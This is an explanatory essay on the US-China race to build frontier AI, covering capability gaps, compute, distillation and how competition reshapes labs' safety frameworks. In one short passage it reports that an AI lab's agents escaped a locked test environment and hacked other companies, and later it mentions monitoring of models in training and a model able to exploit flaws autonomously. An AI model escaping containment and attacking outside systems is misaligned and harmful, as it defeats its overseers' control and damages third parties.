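# The race to build frontier AI, and how to judge proposals to slow it

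## The race, the parties and the steps in judging a proposal

Frontier AI models are those at or near the highest capability yet reached. A handful of companies, backed by the United States and China, build these models and compete to build the next ones first. Many of the people building them think the pace is dangerous, but many also think that if they alone slowed down, they would only give the lead to a rival who cares less about the danger. Proposals to slow the race differ widely in what they would limit, whom they would bind and how they would verify compliance.

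In this debate, racing means developing AI faster or less carefully than a developer would if no rival were close. A company without competitors might also hurry, for profit or to develop new medicines sooner, but that would not be racing. A proposal to slow the race has to reduce the part of the speed that comes from fear of a rival.

### Who competes, and for what

The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) estimates in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that around five companies are in contention, perhaps only two and at most a dozen. The leading American ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, whose DeepMind laboratory develops Gemini; Meta; and Elon Musk's companies, which develop Grok. Their Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

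The companies are investing heavily because they hope for a very large market. Ferguson assumes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle will invest between $4 trillion and $9 trillion over five years, and estimates that the higher sum would need about $2.7 trillion of yearly revenue to earn a 10 per cent return. A firm that slowed down alone would risk losing its share of that revenue. Some of the same firms also fear what they are building. In a September 2026 post quoted in Axios's *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to go on at full speed for much longer. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Anthropic also has a political aim, and in May 2026 it urged the US government to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months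 over China.

US officials describe the stakes of the AI race with China as very high. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of the Chinese, "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters," according to Axios. Vice President Vance has warned that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", and Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer expects a country that falls behind China on AI to fall behind everywhere. The law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson (2026) collect these statements in *The AI Race Isn't Real* as examples of a way of thinking they reject.

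China's aims are harder to establish. Ferguson infers from China's lag in advanced chips and frontier models that its leaders feel insecure, though the country leads in electricity generation and builds data centres faster. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) finds no clear public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) before the United States does. It adds that Washington has let some advanced Nvidia chips go to China, which a government intent on racing would be unlikely to do. The lack of public signs should lower confidence that China is racing, but a secret programme would leave few such signs, so it doesn't settle the matter.

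### Three contests under one name

The phrase "AI arms race" runs together commercial competition, rivalry between states over general AI capability, and competition in military AI.

Companies compete for customers, staff and capital. Arbel and Tokson doubt that any company can win this contest permanently, because users switch between models based on cost and convenience, and leaderboard rankings change from month to month.

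States compete over general capability because AI is more like electricity than a missile, as Scharre (2021) pointed out in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. Early adopters of such technologies can pull far ahead. In 1790 Europe had about a quarter of the world's manufacturing output and China about a third; by 1900, after Europe had industrialised, Europe had 62 per cent and China 6 per cent. Such a contest also involves putting the technology to use. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* treats bringing AI into the armed forces and spreading it through the economy as separate races, and a country could lead in one while trailing in the other.

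Of these contests, only the competition in military AI could be an arms race in the strict sense, and Scharre denied that it was one. He took his test from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who reserved the term for rivals whose military spending grows by more than 10 per cent a year, when 4 to 5 per cent is usual. AI research made up about $5 billion of the US defence budget for 2020, or 0.7 per cent. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1 per cent and spoke of an "adoption competition". The Pentagon's request for AI grew from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That is about 31 per cent a year, much faster than Wallace's threshold, but he applied the threshold to a country's whole military budget, and AI is still a very small part of that.

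People who confuse the three contests can use the urgency of one to justify what they want in another. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Facebook's handling of personal data, he warned them that limits on facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) traces how this argument has come to dominate debate since 2022, against both domestic regulation and binding international commitments. Confusing the contests also misleads people who want restraint. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not change the contest for customers, and a pact among American companies would not bind Chinese ones such as DeepSeek.

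### How a precaution becomes a threat

Suppose one of two neighbouring countries enlarges its army because it fears invasion. The neighbour sees more soldiers but can't tell why they are there, so it enlarges its own army, which seems to confirm the first country's fears. Both have spent more and neither is safer, though neither wanted a war. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gave the standard account of it, and *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (Glaser, 1997) stressed that it can lead even states with compatible goals to fight. Scharre gives poison gas as a historical example. Germany developed it before and during the First World War partly out of fear that France was working on the same weapon, and soldiers on both sides suffered for no significant military gain.

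Anthropic's Mythos model shows how the dilemma can arise with AI. The model found serious flaws in widely used software, including a 27-year-old one that let an attacker crash any computer running the OpenBSD operating system. Anthropic gave more than 50 large organisations access to the model to find and repair such flaws. This looks like a precaution from Washington, but from Beijing it looks like an American company has a tool that can break into most systems and has shared it with other American companies. Ferguson thinks Xi Jinping might reasonably fear an attack and consider moving first, perhaps against Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Ferguson is inferring how Xi must feel and cites no Chinese document as evidence.

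Jervis expected the dilemma to ease where defence has the advantage over attack and where each side can tell the two apart. AI meets neither condition well. An attacker on a computer network needs only one flaw, while the defender has to repair them all. Civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, as Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Still, Glaser held that arming can be a state's rational choice even when its rival will respond in kind. Anyone who proposes restraint therefore needs to give some account of what the rival wants.

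### Why a small lead seems decisive

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems do much of the work of building more capable successors. A model writes code and runs experiments for the team training the next model. The team finishes sooner, or with a better result, and the new model then does more of the work on the one after it.

Part of this loop is already operating. According to Fortune (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Claude produced more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged into its systems, and that engineers shipped about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. They added that AI could not yet design and train its successors without people directing each step. The volume of code shows how much labour AI has taken over but is a poor guide to how much faster the models improve.

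A hypothetical example shows why the prospect of AI speeding up AI research changes the value of a lead. Suppose one company is three months ahead of another when AI begins to speed up the leader's research tenfold. By the time the follower reaches the same point, the leader has made thirty months' worth of progress at the old rate. If the follower's research then speeds up tenfold too, it needs three months to reach the leader's current position. The lead is still three months, but the gap in capability is ten times as large.

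Whether a three-month lead is decisive depends on what the leader can do in that time. Arbel and Tokson argue that a lasting victory would require the winner to disable the loser permanently, by conquest or a credible threat of annihilation. They also expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to limit the acceleration. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI could not reliably disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues are less sure, because people may be no better at foreseeing what a superintelligence could do than gorillas are at foreseeing what people can do. Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon, points out that a government that expects its rival to gain a disarming advantage may attack to prevent it, even if that expectation is wrong.

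### How opinion moved

The first formal model of an AI race dates from 2013, when Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman described teams that skimp on safety to finish first. AI races remained a specialist subject until March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause, meaning a halt to some class of AI development for a set time or until a condition is met. By contrast, in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach human-level general AI, and in 2025 the Trump administration titled its AI plan "Winning the Race".

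In 2026 calls for restraint came from inside the AI companies. Anthropic said in June that the world should have the option to slow or pause. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Pacing means slowing capability gains without halting them, so that safety work can keep up. A week later more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to help develop the tools for pacing. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for preparation, not an immediate slowdown. In September Altman, Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry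 to slow down. Two days later President Trump answered that whoever wins with AI wins, according to Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026).

### Two opposed conclusions

People who think racing is unavoidable point out that no authority can enforce a bargain between the United States and China. Each would gain enormously by cheating, and software is easy to hide. A company that stops alone changes little, and eWeek's *Anthropic Warning* reports that Anthropic itself says so. A country that stops alone may find itself at the mercy of a government that never meant to stop, and a dictatorship with superintelligence could make itself permanent. If somebody will build superintelligence anyway, they conclude, one should back the company or country most likely both to win and to use the victory well, and help it get far enough ahead to have time for caution.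 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in 2024. He argued that the leader can use part of a comfortable lead to do extra alignment work at the critical moment, and can then set the terms of an international safety regime from a position of strength.

Those who think that agreement can slow the race first question whether the prize is worth winning. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Katja Grace (2026) compares the competitors to cities that hurry to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The fact that every city is doing this does not show that it is wise. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, and says that his company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. If the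 first to finish may lose control of what it has built, then both powers prefer mutual restraint to a race, and each races only because it expects the other to. Inspection, shared research and a record of kept promises can change those expectations. Washington and Moscow limited their nuclear arsenals while each still wanted the other's political system to end. Ferguson adds that China has reason to negotiate now because it is behind, although by his own account the Soviet Union would not discuss limits until it had caught up.

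### The questions to put to a proposal

The two camps agree that one party can achieve little by stopping alone. Their quarrel turns on matters that evidence can inform, and a reader can put them to any proposal as questions, in this order:

1. How close is the race? If the proposal slows only the leader, is the delay shorter than the lead, meaning the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability?
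2. What does competition do to safety now, and would developers spend the time they gained on making their systems safer?
3. What does each party stand to gain and lose? In a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so a promise needs penalties behind it. In a stag hunt each side prefers restraint if it trusts the other to hold back, so good information may be enough.
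4. Is racing truly unavoidable here, or have rivals under similar pressure held back before?
5. What exactly would the proposal limit, for whom and for how long? Does it restrict the training of models, their release, or the computing power that both require?
6. How would each party find out whether the others comply?
7. What would a party lose by cheating or walking out, and who would make it pay?
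8. Would the governments and companies whose consent the proposal needs actually give it?
9. Would the proposal leave the world safer than backing the best-placed developer would?

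## Measuring how close the race is

A lead is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level, so nobody can observe it directly. Analysts usually measure instead how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. The two figures match only if the follower advances as fast as the leader did. It will go faster if it can copy the leader and slower if it is short of chips.

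### From index points to months

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, beating the previous high of 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so Fable's 5-point gain equals about 4.3 months of progress.

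Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The model's gain equaled four months of average progress, but Anthropic's public lead lasted about a week. By 17 November, Epoch was reporting that a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had roughly tied Fable 5.2.

The calculation is correct, but it compares Fable 5.2 with the last model OpenAI had released, and OpenAI had a better one nearly ready. Each company releases a new model every few months, so whichever released one last tends to appear to be ahead. An accurate comparison would use models at the same stage of development, but outsiders can't see models before they are released.

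A five-point gap is also close to the smallest difference the index can reliably measure. Epoch gives the older GPT-5.2 a score of 152, with a margin of error from about 149 to 157. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, while Epoch's November comparison used 169. At 14 points a year, that three-point discrepancy alone equals about two and a half months of progress.

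Converting points to months at a fixed rate can also mislead, because the same gap in points represents less time when progress speeds up. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by 8 points and four months on average. At 14 points a year, 8 points would equal nearly seven months. The two figures are consistent if the frontier has recently advanced about 24 points a year, and at that rate Fable's 5 points would equal only two and a half months.

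A single score also doesn't show which model leads in each skill. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, but judged it bad at software engineering. If AI's main strategic value is to speed up AI research, a company could come second on the index and still lead in the skill that matters most. A high score doesn't guarantee useful work either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own office, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

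A company thinking of slowing down alone therefore has a lead of between zero and a few months over its nearest American rival. A halt of more than a few weeks would probably use up that lead.

### How far Chinese models trail

The gap between countries is wider and steadier. Every model at the top of Epoch's index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. For example, OpenAI's o3 scored almost 147 in April 2025. Nearly seven months later, in November, Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored 145. That just about matched o3, since the two margins of error overlap.

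The US government's test centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reaches similar figures using a different method. CAISI judged that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models. It used nine tests, including two that developers could not have trained on, one of which CAISI had built itself. CAISI (2026) also found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, an American model released six months earlier. In hacking, GLM-5.2 matched an American model from February, a lag of four months. According to The Decoder, Britain's AI Security Institute put the lag of open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

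Most of these estimates fall between four and eight months. They aren't fully independent, since all of them rely on released models and some of the tests overlap, but they are the best available. If every American developer stopped while Chinese developers kept going at their usual pace, the Americans would probably still be ahead after three months, but probably not after a year.

### What spoils an estimate

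Newspapers usually report the gap between the U.S. and China as a percentage, and by that measure it almost disappeared in 2026. Rogelberg (2026) reported Stanford University's finding that China had nearly closed the gap. Stanford used Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* gives the difference on Arena as 2.7 per cent in March. Bloomberg's analysts put the gap at 6 per cent in June, down from 9 per cent in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record.

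At the end of October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis replaced its questions with harder ones. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, an essay on why American models are ahead again, the Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 now leads with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is twelfth with 47. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth under the old questions. Those questions were saturated, meaning that the best models already answered so many correctly that a better model could score only slightly higher. 祁 thinks the new ranking is fairer because it gives more weight to long programming and research tasks.

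Percentages would be a poor guide even on a fresh test, because they don't convert into time. Fable 5.2's 5-point lead over a score of 169 was also 3 per cent, and by the usual conversion those 5 points were four months of work.

Unreleased models distort comparisons in a way that is harder to correct. When Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organisations instead of the public, anyone who judged the company by its public products would have underestimated it. American developers sell access to closed models and can keep a stronger one for their own research, whereas Chinese developers publish many of their best models soon after training them. The true gap may therefore be larger than the gap between public models, though a Chinese company or ministry could also be withholding a stronger model.

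Many of the people who estimate how close the race is also gain from a particular answer. On 16 July 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3. The model beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests that Moonshot chose to publish, and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). The next day, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Six days after that, the British and American government institutes published hacking tests of Kimi K3 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). It took full control of the target program in none of 41 trials, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32, and the best American models reached between 28 and 29.

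The institutes' result deserves more weight than Moonshot's, because Moonshot picked its own tests. But the institutes tested only hacking, and both belong to governments with a stake in the race. Alarm about a closing gap also helps American companies that want lighter regulation, and the same figures are flattering to Chinese readers of China Daily. How much weight any estimate deserves depends partly on who ran the test and whether the developer could have prepared for it.

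### Compute, chips, money and people

Test scores measure existing models. Compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run models, is a better guide to how fast each side can move next. Analysts count it in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that they divide a chip's peak number of operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100 chip. This method doesn't account for memory, the speed of the links between chips or the quality of the software, all of which affect how much of that peak a developer can use.

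*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, from satellite pictures and company documents. The site has about 7 per cent of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the Chinese site at 81,000 H100-equivalents and projects 141,000 by early 2028, which would still leave it far behind Colossus 2.

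Comparing two buildings isn't enough to compare two countries, though. Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad, about a million H100-equivalents in 2026 and perhaps 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. The 2026 figure is twelve times Horinger's capacity. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 24 gigawatts of data centres in China and 56 in the United States, so China has 43 per cent of the American total. But they include data centres of every kind, and ordinary ones are of little use for AI training. They also note that published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15.

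China's strongest input is electricity, and Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, report that its new power plants could help it narrow the gap. But power is of little use without chips, and American export controls restrict China's access to them. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei is most constrained by its supply of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI calculated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

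The Council on Foreign Relations puts Huawei further behind. It says that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still have less than half of Nvidia's output, which implies a gap of more than 200 to one. The two estimates may compare different years, but the Council's article also argues for keeping export controls. It says that if Washington let China buy three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. The US lead in chips therefore depends partly on export controls, which Washington can reverse.

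Private investment is similarly unbalanced. Investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, about 23 times the $12.4 billion that went into Chinese AI, though CIW warns that Chinese state funds complicate the comparison.

Talent is harder to count, because researchers move and take their knowledge with them. The think tank MacroPolo studied the leading authors at a major AI conference in 2022 and found that 47 per cent had taken their first degree in China, but 42 per cent worked at American institutions and only 28 per cent at Chinese ones. Patents measure volume better than quality. China holds 74 per cent of the world's AI patents, but American patents attract more than half of the citations. The number of capable teams may matter more to anyone designing an agreement. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three leading companies in the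 United States and dozens of strong ones in China, so a promise from one or two Chinese companies would not bind the many others.

The Americans lead by months, although with over 20 times the money and chip output they might be expected to lead by years. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) makes the same observation, that American companies have far more resources but "can't seem to pull away". The two possible explanations are that Chinese developers use their chips more efficiently and that they copy the Americans.

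### Distillation and the life of a lead

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The follower opens accounts with the leader's service, sends it many tasks and saves the replies. For programming, the valuable part is the record of how the stronger model searched the code, tested a fix, failed and tried again. The follower then trains its own model to reproduce that behaviour, which costs far less than discovering it by trial and error.

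Anthropic said in February 2026 that teams linked to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September it reported a larger campaign. 祁 points out that these are Anthropic's own findings and that the Chinese companies have not publicly confirmed all the details. US agencies also accused six Chinese companies of the practice in September, but *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites analysts who think it is not the only explanation. Sixteen million exchanges show that somebody tried to copy on a large scale, but they don't measure how much better the copies became.

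The Decoder cites Kimi K3's weak hacking results as support for the accusation. This is plausible, since a follower can copy only what the stronger model will do for a customer, and the public versions of American models have safeguards against hacking. But Moonshot may simply have spent less effort on hacking than on programming.

If copying explains most of China's progress, American companies can lengthen their lead by guarding access to their models. A pause would also shrink their lead by less than the length of the pause, because followers would soon run out of new material to copy. If efficiency explains most of China's progress, Chinese developers would keep catching up throughout the pause.

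American companies have now begun to restrict distillation, so the next year or two should provide a test. 祁 suspects that the gap is already widening, and for a second reason. He cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, probably because the company uses AI heavily in its own research. If followers can copy less while the leader's own models speed up its work, the lead should grow. 祁 concedes that there isn't yet enough evidence of a lasting difference. His ranking changed when the tests changed, so it is weak evidence of a trend.

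### What China is racing for

A lead also matters less if the follower has a different goal. Chinese policy documents mostly describe a contest to use AI widely. The State Council's 2017 plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, but sets none for superintelligence. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications, though he also called for self-reliance in advanced chips.

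Some Chinese companies aim to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that this was his goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that it was only a starting point and that the final goal was superintelligence. The city of Beijing has had a programme to promote general AI since 2023. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University argue that Chinese scientists are also pursuing general AI by routes other than large language models, such as imitating the brain. Counting chips would miss much of that work.

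Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the race to superintelligence is largely a story that Americans tell. Like Rendall and colleagues, he found little evidence that the Chinese state was racing to build superintelligence. He argued that American companies and officials used the story to resist regulation and attract support, and that it could come true if Beijing started to believe it.

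The pattern of investment partly fits Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. A government in a headlong race would probably gather its best chips in one place, and one of China's largest sites has a fourteenth of the capacity of Colossus 2. But a shortage of chips would produce the same pattern. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reported that in January 2026 Chinese technology leaders were playing down the idea that they would soon overtake the United States. That could also reflect a lack of resources more than a lack of ambition.

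On balance, the public evidence suggests that the Chinese state's priority is wide use of AI, though China also has several ambitious AI companies. This weakens the claim that China would race to build superintelligence as soon as America slowed down, but it doesn't show that China would stop advancing. A country that wants good AI in every factory still has reason to stay within a few months of the frontier, and China's leaders could change their priority if they came to think that a permanent American victory was near.

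### The missile gap

In the late 1950s the United States misjudged whether it was behind the Soviet Union in missiles, and the error helped drive an arms race. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to America. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In 1958 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. The US Air Force, which wanted missiles and bombers of its own, pressed for high estimates. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the country had fallen behind.

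The first successful American spy satellite returned its pictures in August 1960. By September 1961 the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. Later accounts put the number of operational Soviet missiles at about four, fewer than America had.

The correction did not stop the build-up. The Kennedy administration still ordered 1,000 Minuteman missiles, partly because Congress and the Air Force wanted more. The Soviet Union was now in fact behind, which was one of Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba in 1962. Over the following decade, it built a large arsenal of its own.

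The analysts of 1958 had estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could produce, and the public took this for the number they were producing. People can easily make the same mistake with figures for China's power stations, patents and AI companies, because these also describe what a country could do. Photographs settled the question of Soviet missiles in 1961 because launchers are large and stay in place. Epoch's analysts can likewise estimate a data centre's computing power from the cooling equipment in satellite pictures, but they can't tell from the pictures how capable the models trained there are.

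## How competition changes companies' safety decisions

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in March 2023. No American developer is now that far ahead of its nearest domestic rival, so a company that took six months today would probably be overtaken before it finished testing. Companies clearly have an incentive to hurry, but it is harder to establish whether they have cut safety work because of it.

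### From investors to testers

The pressure starts with how developers raise and spend money. They raise it by promising fast growth and commit much of it to chips and data centres, often years ahead. They must pay those bills whether or not they have a new model to sell. Many people outside the industry have also bet on that growth. Axios estimates that expectations about AI now drive roughly 40 per cent of the American stock market.

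The revenue has to come from customers, who can easily switch to a better or cheaper model. A company with a finished model therefore has bills to pay and may lose customers to a rival that is preparing its own launch. The frontier on Epoch's index has recently risen by one to two points a month, so a model held back for another month of testing loses that much relative to the frontier. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 set the index's record by only five points.

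Safety work also takes up computing power. In July 2026, OpenAI's escaped agents hacked companies including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then extended its monitoring of models in training. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power that the monitored work uses. A company that monitors its work this way can therefore do about a sixth less of it than a rival that has the same chips but skips the monitoring.

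Companies face the same choice with staff. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, cites a pay package of more than $200 million that Meta used to hire one engineer from Apple. When talent is this expensive, a manager who assigns a strong researcher to safety gives up a lot of valuable work elsewhere. Felstead argues that competition distorts the costs and benefits of responsible development, though he allows that customers or the fear of regulation may make some safety profitable. A delay hurts the company immediately, while a serious accident may never happen and would mostly harm outsiders.

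People inside the companies describe the pressure in similar terms. The employees who called for pacing in July 2026 wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one company from slowing down alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns of a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives". These insiders are well placed to know how competition affects their companies, but it is also a convenient explanation for an executive because it makes a choice look forced.

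### Shorter tests and smaller teams

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine some new models, down from months. The Decoder noted that these reports came shortly before OpenAI published a new version of its safety rules, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI gives a technical reason in that document for changing how it tests. The company says new methods let it improve models with less training, so it releases them more often and wanted automated tests that could keep up, along with occasional deeper studies by experts.

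Automated tests can do in hours what used to take people weeks, so shorter testing isn't necessarily worse. But automated tests look mainly for dangers people have already thought of. The new arrangement also fits the testing to the release schedule, whereas a cautious company might have scheduled the release around the testing.

In October 2024, Anthropic also changed its timetable, allowing six months of improvements between full assessments of a model instead of three. It said the shorter interval had led its teams to prioritize frequent testing over good testing. This is a reasonable argument whether or not a company has competitors.

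The evidence on staffing is thinner. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Even if the report is right, the reorganisation may have moved people without reducing the work they do. The number of people assessing these risks before and after July would be better evidence than whether one team still exists.

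### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

The companies' written rules are firmer evidence than anonymous reports because they record, ahead of any particular launch, how a company plans to respond to its rivals. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and defines two thresholds for each. A model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

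Under one clause, if OpenAI can rigorously confirm that a rival has developed or released such a model without comparable safeguards, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It may do so only if it judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its own safeguards "more protective" than the rival's, and give outsiders evidence that they are.

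Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause the day after OpenAI published it. The requirement about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because the more danger a rival has already created, the less OpenAI would add by relaxing its own safeguards. A reckless rival therefore makes the requirement easier to meet. The requirement to stay more protective prevents OpenAI from matching the rival's weaker safeguards, but it still lets the least careful developer determine the minimum for everyone who adopts a similar clause.

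Rivals also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, reviews an ordinary release, it must consider the risk that other companies' models already pose, and OpenAI need not announce that it has done so. The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he appoints, makes the final decision, which the board can reverse.

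In its charter, by contrast, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. But OpenAI would itself decide whether a rival qualified.

The 2025 framework still appears to be in force. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, the company announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework for its new practices. OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed no replacement among its posts between 7 October and 9 November.

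The delay mattered because OpenAI had meanwhile built a model that reached the higher threshold. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the rules before any model became Critical, and committed to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that it had, and the company released the model that month. Given the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

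This was not clearly a breach. OpenAI stopped many of its Astra workloads in August, moved others into more secure environments and specified stronger safeguards before the release. But it decided what a Critical model required during the same few weeks it was preparing to sell one. A company under no pressure could have finished those rules before preparing the model for sale.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

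Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. PC Gamer quotes its commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures could not keep up. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy defined capability thresholds and the safeguards that each one required. In the first version, Anthropic said it could envisage loosening its restrictions in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless actor. In October 2024 it added a footnote saying that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed one of the thresholds without equivalent protection.

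The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, records the revisions. These are the ones that bear most on how strict the policy is:

| Version | What Anthropic changed | The reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Allowed six months of improvements between full assessments, up from three | Frequent assessments left less time for thorough ones |
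| 2.1, March 2025 | Dropped its promise to define the tests for the next safety level in advance | The promise added needless complexity |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Stopped requiring its current security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders | Theft by employees adds little to the risks from models at this level |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and dropped the promise to pause | One developer cannot keep the overall risk low |
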